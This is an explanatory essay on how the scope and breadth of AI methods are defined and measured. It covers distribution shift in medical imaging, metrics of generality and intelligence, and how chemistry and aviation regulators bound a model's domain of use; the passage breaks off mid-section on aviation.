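# How widely an AI method works: defining, measuring and choosing its scope

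## What does it mean for an AI method to generalise?

An AI method generalises when it succeeds on cases that played no part in building it. A spam filter has to sort messages written after it was built, and a model that reads X-rays has to read those of future patients. "Method" can mean a training algorithm (a procedure that turns data into a model), a trained model (what the procedure produces) or a deployed system (a model together with the software, settings and people around it). A claim about one of these is easy to mistake for a claim about another.

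An environment is a set of conditions in which a method is used, such as a hospital, a type of task or a user population, with its own distribution of cases. The scope of a method is the set of environments in which it meets a stated standard of performance. People who buy, regulate or rely on an AI system want to know its scope, but they cannot learn it from the usual test score.

### One model, two hospitals

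A model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays may be trained on images from one hospital and then used at another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this with 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a patient-care network in Indiana. They divided the patients at Mount Sinai and the NIH into fixed groups. Images from 70% of the patients formed the training data, from which the model learned its parameters. Images from another 10% were used to choose settings, and images from the remaining 20% formed the test data, which were used only after training had ended.

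Let x be an image, y its correct label (pneumonia or not) and f the trained model, so that f(x) is the model's prediction. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on a single prediction; the simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Let P be the distribution of the hospital's cases, that is, how often each combination of image and label turns up there. The risk of the model, also called its expected error, is its average loss over that whole distribution:

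R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because nobody knows P, so developers estimate it with the average loss on the test data. The estimate is sound if training and test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and no case carries information about another.

This condition is easy to break without noticing. Two X-rays of the same patient are not independent, which is a good reason to split the data by patient. Developers who return to the same test set after every revision also fit their model to it, so the reported score becomes less accurate. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this a major problem for regulators.

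The classical mathematics of generalisation assumes i.i.d. data. The "probably approximately correct" framework, for instance, concerns whether a model fitted to a random sample will, most of the time, have a low error on new data from the same distribution. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) reviewed the main theories in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* and concluded that they barely cover data from a different distribution, and that no general guarantee exists for such data.

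A second hospital is an example of this. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model from Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new patients at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at the NIH. The model from the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 at the NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither model did significantly worse in Indiana than at its original hospital, but the Indiana data held only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a sizeable drop.

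In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes the risk at the second hospital, whose distribution is Q, as R(f, Q) = R(f, P) + Δ, where Δ is the change in risk when the distribution changes from P to Q. Δ can be negative if the second hospital's cases are easier. Testing at the first hospital can estimate R(f, P) precisely, but it leaves Δ unknown however large the test is.

Δ persists in newer work. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), every network design did well on the dataset it was trained on and consistently poorly on the others. The size of the drop depended more on the pair of datasets than on the design. So it makes little sense to call one of these networks "robust" without naming the datasets it was trained and tested on.

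### What changes between the hospitals

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a method is trained on and the data it is used on. Castro and colleagues point out that if the two could differ in any way, training would be pointless, because the error at the second hospital could be arbitrarily large. Researchers therefore classify shifts by which parts of the distribution change and which stay the same. The distribution of cases factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), and each kind of shift changes one factor.

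In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between the hospitals, while P(y|x), the chance of disease given the image, stays the same. Castro and colleagues imagine a model trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine, mostly of older patients, then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines and a different mix of ages. They treat the two changes separately because a different age mix changes the anatomy, while a weaker scanner changes only the image of it.

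In *label shift*, also called prevalence shift, the label frequencies P(y) change while P(x|y), the way the disease looks in people who have it, stays the same. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of an outbreak, which can cause label shift within a single hospital.

Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common on X-rays with pneumonia as on X-rays without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that shadow has an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai's rate and an 11% chance at the NIH's. The shadow means the same thing biologically, but a model that outputs 84% in both places is badly wrong in one of them. Changing only the prevalence has therefore changed P(y|x) too, so "P(y) changes" and "P(y|x) changes" are not mutually exclusive. Label shift is defined by P(x|y)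 staying the same, which also makes it possible to correct the model once someone knows the new prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that spots early tumours in the oesophagus, says that label shift causes problems in the model's probabilities, the rule that turns a score into a decision, and the assessment of performance.

In *concept shift*, P(y|x) changes because the rule linking images to labels is different. For example, one hospital grades lesions on a slightly different scale, or has trainees label the images where the other used senior radiologists. The same image then has a different correct label, so reading images better won't help. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy short of relabelling, unless one can make assumptions about how the labelling changed. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal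 Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, rank concept shift as the most severe kind. They also add *conditional shift*, in which P(x|y) changes because the disease itself looks different, as when tumours have a different shape in another population.

Hospitals rarely differ in only one respect. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) has a category for mixed shifts, and the pneumonia data would belong in it. The average patient was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH, prevalence differed almost thirtyfold, and two different programs extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. Something else about the images or labels must have differed too, because AUC compares sick cases with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each, so prevalence alone cannot explain the lower AUC.

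This makes reported drops in performance hard to interpret. In *SAGE* (2026), networks trained on a European collection of endoscopy images had F1 scores 0.67 to 0.75 lower on images from South Asia (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms). The researchers attribute the drop to population shift, but they also had to map one collection's disease categories onto the other's, so part of the drop may come from the labels.

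Some data shifts do not harm a model's performance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that every batch of images from outside sites looked clearly different from the home site's, but the size of that difference did not reliably predict whether the model's performance would suffer.

### Three claims behind one word

Saying that an AI method generalises can mean that a trained model works on new cases from the environment it was trained in, that a trained model works in new environments, or that a training algorithm produces good models when rerun on new problems.

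*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) uses two example products to distinguish models from the algorithms that train them. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and builds it into every unit, so it needs the best classifier it can get. A company that sells an email program with a trainable junk filter ships the learning algorithm, which trains a separate filter for each user on the messages that user flags. Dietterich describes the question of which of two algorithms will do better in new domains as perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in machine learning.

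A hospital study shows how these claims differ. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022) built one automated training pipeline and ran it separately at three German hospitals to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury from patient records. In daily use, each hospital's own models had an average AUC of 94.2% at discharge, close to the 94.8% they had reached on older records. So the models worked on new cases, and the algorithm worked when rerun. When the researchers applied each hospital's models to the other hospitals' patients, the average fell to 86.3%.

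Whether 86.3% counts as failure depends on the standard. It is well above what the pneumonia models scored at their own hospitals, though on a different task. If a hospital required 90%, the algorithm's scope would cover all three hospitals, while each trained model's scope, going by the averages, would cover only its own. Based on these results, Sun and colleagues recommend a generic process that produces a specialised model for each hospital.

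A high score on new cases can also mean little. When Zech and colleagues trained a model on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, it reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the combined pool, the best figure in the study. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 on NIH patients alone, and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from the difference in prevalence between the two hospitals. Ranking patients by which hospital they attended, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. The i.i.d. condition held and the score was accurate, but most of what it measured was of no use to a doctor at either hospital.

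A classifier can also work widely when there is no learning algorithm to rerun. As Dietterich notes, someone could write a classifier down after interviewing an expert. Such a rule might work in every hospital in the country.

*Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) describes nnU-Net, an algorithm that works when rerun on new collections of images. It configures and trains a model to outline organs, tumours or cells in each collection without manual adjustment, and it performed strongly across 49 tasks. Each task gets its own model, and a model trained to outline livers is not expected to outline hearts. The algorithm also has limits. Its designers developed it around one measure of overlap between outlines, and they acknowledge that some electron microscopy tasks may need manual changes to match the best results.

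### Transfer, fine-tuning and foundation models

The pneumonia model's network first learned to sort everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. Zech and colleagues then trained it further on X-rays. The first stage is called pretraining and the second is called fine-tuning. Transfer is the effect that training on one task or environment has on performance in another.

Developers don't always get the positive transfer they hope for. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) describes pretraining on ImageNet as the usual start for small medical datasets, but cites earlier work that found less benefit than expected in some settings. Transfer can also be negative. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), a model trained only on the home dataset did best on that dataset. Adding one outside dataset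 to the training data made it worse there, and adding two made it worse still. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious cases the model caught dropped from about 66% to between 53% and 55%.

A hospital that receives a model trained elsewhere can use it as it is, reset its alarm threshold with local data, or fine-tune it on local data. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* compared these three options for COVID-19 screening, using data from four NHS Trusts (the bodies that run public hospitals in England). In a nursing-home study, *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, a pretrained clinical model lost accuracy in the new population. Local adaptation recovered much of the loss, and generally recovered more with more local data.

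Results like that are good for the hospital, but they support a narrower claim than people tend to draw. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so the model that works at the second hospital is different from the original. Its success is evidence of positive transfer and of a good adaptation procedure, but the original model's scope is no wider than before.

A foundation model takes pretraining much further. Its developers train it on broad data, and other people then adapt or prompt it for many uses. Zhao describes the training distribution as a weighted mixture, α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + …, with one component for each data source. Prompting means putting instructions, and sometimes a few worked examples, into the model's input without changing its parameters. Zhao compares these examples to a tiny dataset from the target environment. They can convey a labelling convention, a vocabulary or a local rule,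 but unrepresentative examples can just as easily convey the wrong one. The same foundation model with two different prompts amounts to two deployed systems, which may have different scopes.

### When nobody knows the training distribution

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different distribution than the training data. The term is easy to apply to the Mount Sinai model. Its training images came from one hospital between 2009 and 2016, so images from anywhere else are OOD. The term is much harder to apply to a large language model (a foundation model trained mainly on text).

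Zhao observes that a model's training mixture is usually opaque, which makes it hard to say which target distributions it covers, and that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. In the worst case, the training data include the benchmark.

Even full disclosure of the training data would not always settle whether a request is in-distribution. A dataset that covers much of the public web contains something related to almost any request. A question about a rare disease may belong to a component with a tiny weight in the mixture, which makes it technically in-distribution even though the model has had very little to learn from. Being in or out of distribution therefore becomes a matter of degree. Training also runs in stages, typically pretraining, then fine-tuning, then learning from people's preferences between answers. Each stage has its own distribution,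 so a request can be ordinary for one stage and unfamiliar to the next. More than the text of the request can shift, and Zhao counts tools, goals, prompt formats and the scoring method as parts of the target distribution.

A partial solution is to measure distance from a known starting point. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) has a model learn from a seed problem, then tests it on variants that share less and less with that problem. The variants range from an exact copy, to the same problem with its surface details changed, to other problems in the same category, and finally to problems in the same broad domain. Plotting success against distance shows how far the learning transfers, and can be used to compare examples in a prompt, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). However, the distance is measured only from the seed problem, so a distant variant may still have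 a near-duplicate in the pretraining data.

For models of this kind, it is usually more informative to specify the environment, such as the hospital, patients, prompt and standard, than to use a binary label. A test can show whether a model meets the standard in that environment, even when nobody knows what was in the training data.

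## How can the breadth of a method be defined and put into numbers?

Testing a model in one environment shows how well it works only in that environment. Measuring how widely it works requires combining results from many environments into one number, and reasonable ways of combining them can produce different rankings of the same two models by breadth.

### Scope as a set of environments

Let E be the set of environments under consideration, R_e(h) the risk of method h in environment e, and τ a threshold that the risk must stay below. The scope of h is then the set

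S(h) = {e in E : R_e(h) < τ}.

Breadth is the size of that set. Some environments matter more than others, so each gets a weight w(e), with all the weights adding up to 1, and the breadth of h is the total weight of the environments in its scope:

B(h) = Σ w(e), summed over every e in S(h).

This works unchanged for a trained model, but for a training algorithm, R_e(h) must mean the risk of the model the algorithm produces when someone reruns it on data from e, as happened at the three German hospitals.

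The table below gives invented error rates for two trained models at four sites.

| Environment | Share of patients | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital | 50% | 2% | 11% |
| Suburban hospital | 30% | 4% | 9% |
| Rural hospital | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Mobile clinic | 10% | 30% | 8% |

If errors must stay below 5%, model A works at two sites and model B at none. If the limit is 10%, A still works at two sites but B works at three, so relaxing the limit makes B the broader model.

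With the limit still at 10%, the comparison depends on the weights. B wins by three to two if we count sites, but A wins if we count patients, because its scope covers 80% of them and B's covers 50%. A health ministry that wants a working model at every site would probably count sites, and an insurer that pays per patient would count patients. The result also depends on how the environments are listed. If the mobile clinic is really three vans, listing each van separately increases B's lead to five against two without changing any patient's diagnosis.

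The weights matter here because each model works at a site where the other does not. At a limit of 15%, A works at three sites and B at all four, so B's scope contains A's and no choice of weights can make A broader. One can call a method "broader" than another without giving the weights only when its scope contains the other's.

Another option is to summarise the error rates directly, without a threshold. Averaged over patients, A's error is 6.4% and B's is 9.8%. In the worst case, A's is 30% and B's is 11%. For the scope to include every site, the threshold must exceed this worst-case error. The worst case needs no weights, but it is very sensitive to which environments are on the list, because a single one where the method performs very badly can determine the result.

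Between the average and the worst case there is a whole family of compromises. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the generalised mean of a system's scores s₁ to sₙ in n domains:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The power mean with exponent p is the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0 (taken as a limit) and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. The lower p is, the less a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another.

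Fourati applied the formula to scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5, an OpenAI language model from 2025, in ten cognitive domains such as mathematics and visual processing. The results were 58% at p = 1, 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −1. Fourati recommends averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24%.

Nearly all of that fall comes from a single score of zero, for storing new long-term memories. A zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one-millionth. The 16% depends heavily on that choice. One-billionth would have given about 8%, and one-hundredth about 40%.

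The right value of p depends on how many domains each job needs. If each job needs only one, a model that fails in one domain can still do jobs in the others, so the average describes it fairly. If each job needs all ten, the model's weakest domain limits how well it can do every job.

Counting is difficult when there are infinitely many cases. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for scoring the hypotheses that language models propose, treats one hypothesis as more general than another if it gives predictions on a larger set of inputs. Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all produce the output 1. A table of those three pairs fits the data, as do the rules "reverse the digits", "divide the number by itself" and "always answer 1". The table covers three inputs, reversal covers the whole numbers, division covers every number except zero, and the constant rule covers every number.

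Counting inputs cannot separate the last two rules, because both cover infinite sets of the same size. The constant rule counts as broader only because its inputs include all of the other's. In a programming task, where inputs may be words or lists, reversal works on more inputs than division does, so the order changes. He and colleagues therefore measure size against a sample of inputs that they fix in advance for each problem. Their measure also has no risk threshold, so a rule gets credit for any prediction on a new input, right or wrong.

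### A weighted sum over every computable environment

The most ambitious choice of E is everything that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, consider an agent π, meaning any system that acts, observes the result and receives rewards. In each environment μ it can expect some total reward V(π, μ), scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

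Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, arguing that an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, so a test should on average reward it for doing so.

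They compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very basic learner that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table, then mostly repeats the actions that brought the most reward. Deep Blue does superbly in one environment, which has a small weight, and badly in nearly all others. The basic learner scores higher because it learns simple regularities in a great many environments.

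The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a highly complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds.

Υ is an average with no threshold, so it does not show which environments an agent can handle. It also cannot be computed, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical test and noted that the measure is computable only as the limit of better and better approximations.

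The choice of reference computer is a worse problem. Legg and Hutter knew that changing it could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference computers. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that gives zero reward forever to an agent that departs from it. They then choose a reference computer on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets nearly all the weight. On that computer, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. By a similar construction, the agent that is optimal on one reference computer can score close to the minimum on another.

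Leike and Hutter regard these computers as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They conclude that the score is entirely subjective. Such a score can still be useful, since a tester can fix an ordinary reference computer and compare agents on it. But even a tester who includes all computable environments has to choose how to weight them.

Other critics object to the weights themselves. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Description length would be an odd weight for someone buying a medical model, because patients at the mobile clinic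 are no less important if describing them takes a longer program.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects a universal scale. He argues that the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective, and that even human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms when asked for the longest route. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, but they are worse at it in three and effectively unable to do it in four.

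His definitions separate a learning system from the "skill program" it produces for a task, much as a training algorithm differs from a trained model. A task is in the system's scope if it has some value and some course of training would lead the system to produce a good enough skill program. This is a threshold definition like the one above, applied to a training algorithm. In practice, one successful training run proves that a task is in scope, but even a hundred failures don't rule it out, because a better course of training might have worked.

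Chollet then defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a given scope. Each task contributes, roughly,

value × expected [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)],

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution over the tasks. Priors are the relevant information built into the system before training, and experience is the new, relevant information it receives during training.

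Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution departs from the simplest program that fits the training data. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both. If the next case is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails, while a longer program that stores the examples and copies the nearest one succeeds. Formally, generalisation difficulty is

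H(solution | simplest training solution, initial system) ÷ H(solution),

where H(solution) is the length of the shortest program that produces a good enough solution, and the numerator is the length still needed when the simplest training solution and the untrained system are available for free.

These lengths are again Kolmogorov complexities, so nobody can compute them exactly. For instance, nobody knows the shortest program that reads chest X-rays to a given standard, so nobody knows what fraction of it a pretrained network already contains. The values assigned to the tasks are subjective by design. Chollet presents the formula as a guide for research and benchmark design, for which approximations may be enough.

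The formula also takes the scope as an input and measures how efficiently a system learns within it, rather than how broad the system is. Adding a task that the system learns only with a lot of data can lower the average, even though the system can now do more. A foundation model with useful skills in a thousand environments may score poorly if it needed enormous amounts of data to acquire them. That result is reasonable for someone studying learning, but it would mislead a hospital that only wants to know where the finished model works.

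Chollet's ARC benchmarks make the idea testable with abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to memorise. But choosing tasks is again a problem, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### Success plotted against difficulty

An average score does not show which tasks a method fails. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two agents, here called X and Y, on six tasks of four questions each. Both answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly, a mean score of 0.625. X gets two or three questions right in every task, so the variance of its task scores is only 0.016. Y gets full marks on three tasks, three out of four on another and nothing on the remaining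 two, for a variance of 0.203. Someone who equates generality with even scores would choose X as the more general agent.

Sorting the questions by difficulty reverses the conclusion. Y does well on the easy questions and much worse on harder ones. X is about equally erratic at every difficulty level, and it gets every question from one subject wrong. X's task scores looked even because each task mixed questions from several subjects.

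Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot an agent's average success, ψ(u), against the difficulty u of the tasks. They call this the agent characteristic curve. Capability is the area under it:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(u) du, from zero difficulty upwards.

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 7 and nothing beyond has a capability of 7. Capability is therefore measured in the same units as difficulty, and it differs from the average score unless the test has the same number of questions at each difficulty level.

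Generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a single step down. To calculate it, let M = ∫ u·ψ(u) du, which is larger when successes lie further out on the difficulty scale. The spread S and the generality Γ are

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S.

For a perfect step that ends at difficulty c, Ψ = c and M = c²/2, so the spread S is √(c² − c²) = 0 and generality is infinite. If a curve starts at a success probability of 1 and never rises, its height at each difficulty can be read as the chance that the agent has not yet reached its limit. S is then the standard deviation of that limit, so a small spread means that the agent fails at a predictable difficulty.

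We can calculate X and Y for some illustrative curves. Suppose low, medium and high difficulty each take up one unit of the scale, and success at each level is as follows.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success at low difficulty | 0.625 | 1 |
| Success at medium difficulty | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Success at high difficulty | 0.625 | 0 |
| Capability Ψ | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| Spread S | 1.45 | 0.33 |
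| Generality Γ | 0.69 | 3.02 |

The two agents have the same average and the same capability, but Y is more than four times as general. Y is also easier to rely on, because users can guess from a question's difficulty whether Y will get it right, but not whether X will.

Real agents show similar patterns. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but missed easy ones that followed other patterns. Rats that had to remember up to 72 odours mostly had nearly flat curves. The number of odours, meant to measure memory load, did little to predict when they would fail.

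An agent can have high generality but a narrow scope. If it solves every trivial task and nothing else, it has a perfect step and infinite generality, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also report capability. The metric also reveals gaps only in the subjects the test includes, so a chess program tested only on chess problems might look very general.

### Two definitions under one name

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that people should evaluate language models by their generality and stop trying to measure their intelligence. They first define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks Q:

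E_G = E[f(t)], with task t drawn from Q,

where f(t) is the model's score on the task, from 0 to 1. Later they define it as 1/S, the reciprocal of spread, and cite the 2021 work as the source.

These notions are separate. Agents X and Y have the same expected performance but very different spreads. Dhar and colleagues argue that an evaluation based only on the mean cannot distinguish such agents, which is a good argument against their own first definition. A model that solves only trivial tasks can have a perfect step and a poor average.

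Their formula for spread also differs from the 2021 one. It is

S² = ∫ (u − ū)² ψ(u) du,

where ū is the average difficulty of the tasks that the model solves. For a perfect step ending at c, ū is c/2, and the integral comes to c³/12. The 2021 formula gives zero for the same curve.

The difference is substantive, because under the 2025 formula a model counts as less general when it extends flawless performance to harder tasks. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 has a generality of about 3.5, but the figure is about 1.2 for one that solves everything up to difficulty 2. Dividing by the area under the curve, as for an ordinary variance, gives c²/12, which still grows with the difficulty limit c, so the problem remains.

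The formula's result also doesn't depend on where on the scale the successes lie. A model that solves only the tasks between difficulty 9 and 10 gets the same S² of 1/12 as a model that solves only those between 0 and 1. The 2021 formula gives 18 for the first model and 0 for the second. Dhar and colleagues describe a small spread as success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline. That description fits the 2021 formula but not theirs, so the earlier formula is the better choice for measuring generality in this sense.

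Their first definition is still useful as a plain average, but using it means deciding how many tasks to test. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the error of the estimate shrinks as 1/√(nm), for n tasks with m cases each. If so, extra cases could make up for a shortage of tasks. But an earlier step in their proof contains a separate error term of order 1/√n, which comes from the random choice of tasks and does not shrink as cases are added. Suppose a model's true error rate varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An average over four randomly chosen hospitals has a standard error of at least 5 points, even with a million patients at each. With 100 hospitals, that part of the error falls to 1 point.

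### What depends on the tasks and the difficulty scale

Dhar and colleagues say that organising tasks by difficulty makes the results stable when the distribution of tasks shifts. This holds only when the shift changes how many tasks fall at each difficulty level, and not the mix of tasks within a level. If a new test has more hard tasks and fewer easy ones, the plain average falls but the curve of success against difficulty stays the same. If the mix within a level changes, the curve moves too. For example, if half the tasks at some level involve X-rays and half involve CT scans, a model that can read only the X-rays has a success rate of 0.5 at that level. In a hospital where X-rays make up 80% of the tasks at that level, its success rate is 0.8.

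The choice of difficulty scale can also change which agent counts as more general, even when everybody agrees on which tasks are harder. For example, a weaker agent might always succeed up to difficulty 1, succeed half the time from 1 to 3, and always fail beyond that. A stronger agent might always succeed up to 6, succeed half the time from 6 to 7, and always fail beyond that. Their spreads are 1 and 0.5, so the stronger agent is more general. Squaring every difficulty value keeps the tasks in the same order but changes the spreads to 4 and 6.5, which makes the weaker agent more general. The only agent unaffected by such changes is one that always succeeds up to some difficulty and always fails beyond it, because its spread is zero on any scale that keeps the tasks in the same order.

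Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that changing how difficulty is measured can change which classifiers have the highest capability and generality. They rated difficulty in two ways, using the same iris flowers and the same answers from 419 classifiers that sort the flowers into three species by their measurements. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of its closest neighbours in the data belonged to other species. By this measure, a neural network had the highest capability, and a decision tree combined with a simple probabilistic classifier had the highest generality. When they instead rated difficulty by the number of branches a decision tree needed to classify the flower, a linear discriminant had the highest capability and a support vector machine had the highest generality.

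When a task has no obvious internal measure of difficulty, testers may have to define it as hard if most other systems fail it. The result then depends on which systems they include. Adding many copies of a narrow program that solves a few obscure problems would make those problems look easy. Measuring difficulty from the task itself, such as by the number of items to remember, avoids this problem. But the measure still has to reflect what makes the task hard for the system being tested, and a single number may not be enough when a task makes several kinds of demand at once.

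## How do engineers and regulators draw the boundary of a method's use?

A breadth score helps someone compare two models, but an official who has to approve a pesticide or an aircraft needs to know whether a particular case falls within a model's scope. That requires a boundary written down in advance. Chemists define this boundary by the inputs to a trained model, engineers of aircraft and cars by the operating conditions of a deployed system, and European Union lawmakers by the purpose for which a company offers a system. Each boundary is a claim about scope that can be wrong, because a method may fail inside it or work well outside it.

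### Chemistry: bounding the inputs

A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a property of a chemical compound, such as its toxicity, from its structure. In 2004 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five things that regulators should know about such a model. The *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* include a "defined domain of applicability" because every QSAR simplifies and so gives reliable predictions only for some structures, properties and mechanisms. The applicability domain is the space of chemical structures and predicted values in which the model reaches a given reliability.

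The OECD does not prescribe a way to compute the domain, and chemists use several. They usually start from descriptors, which are numbers that describe the compound, such as the size of the molecule or how readily it dissolves in fat. The simplest method takes the lowest and highest value of each descriptor among the training compounds and accepts anything in between. Another accepts a new compound if its distance to the nearest training compound is below some limit. For linear regression models, chemists often compute the leverage:

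h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where x holds the new compound's descriptors, preceded by a 1 for the model's constant term, and X is a table of the same numbers for all the training compounds. Leverage is high when a compound lies far from the average of the training data, especially in a direction in which those data vary little. A common warning limit is 3p/n, for a model with p coefficients and n training compounds.

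An invented model has two descriptors, fat solubility and size, both rescaled, and five training compounds at (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 3). Each compound's nearest neighbour is exactly 1 away, so we set the distance limit to 1. The leverage limit is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. These limits give the following results for three new compounds.

| Compound | Descriptors | Within both ranges? | Distance to nearest training compound | Leverage |
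|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (2.5, 2.0) | Yes | 0.50 (inside) | 0.23 (inside) |
| L | (1.0, 3.0) | Yes | 1.41 (outside) | 5.00 (outside) |
| M | (3.4, 3.0) | No | 0.40 (inside) | 0.78 (inside) |

L's solubility and size are each within the range of the training data, but no training compound combines such low solubility with such a large size. Checking one descriptor at a time misses this. M fails the range check because it is slightly more soluble than any training compound, even though one of those compounds is very similar to it.

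K passes all three checks. Suppose the model predicts that K is harmless because its two nearest neighbours are. Suppose also that K has a DNA-damaging reactive group that none of the training compounds has. Neither descriptor captures this group, so K falls inside the domain even though the prediction is wrong. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) warns of a similar error in models that look for known dangerous fragments, where a prediction of "no effect" may only mean that a compound's dangerous fragment isn't among those the model looks for.

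Adding a descriptor for the reactive group would put K outside the domain, but no list of descriptors removes the problem entirely, since two compounds with almost the same structure sometimes have very different effects. The OECD therefore has assessors check the domain and the reliability of each prediction separately. To judge reliability, they look at how well the model predicted similar substances, whether its training data include all the fragments in the structure, and whether the result fits what toxicologists know about the mechanism. If a compound is near the edge of the domain, they use the reliability check to decide whether to accept the prediction. If it is clearly outside, they should normally disregard the prediction unless there is a good reason to keep it, for example because an experiment is impossible.

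The OECD also notes that a narrower domain generally gives better performance. An accuracy figure for a QSAR means little without its domain. Developers are supposed to measure performance inside the domain they define, so they can raise the published accuracy by excluding difficult compounds, without changing the model.

### Aviation and driving: bounding the conditions

When a system's inputs change with its surroundings, as a camera's view of a runway changes with the hour and the weather, engineers write an operational design domain (ODD), a specification of the conditions under which the system is designed to operate. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where an ODD might restrict a system to certain roads, to daylight or to dry weather.

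The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for machine learning in aviation. EASA's *Concept Paper* covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA offers the paper as early notice of what an approval may require and as a basis for formal rules, but it is not binding law.

One of EASA's use cases is a system that guides a landing by camera. Engineers start with the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system will operate, such as daytime approaches to paved runways. They then derive the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning component, here the network that finds the runway in the image. They list the parameters that could affect the network, such as distance, approach angle, height of the sun, rain and visibility, and give each one a range.

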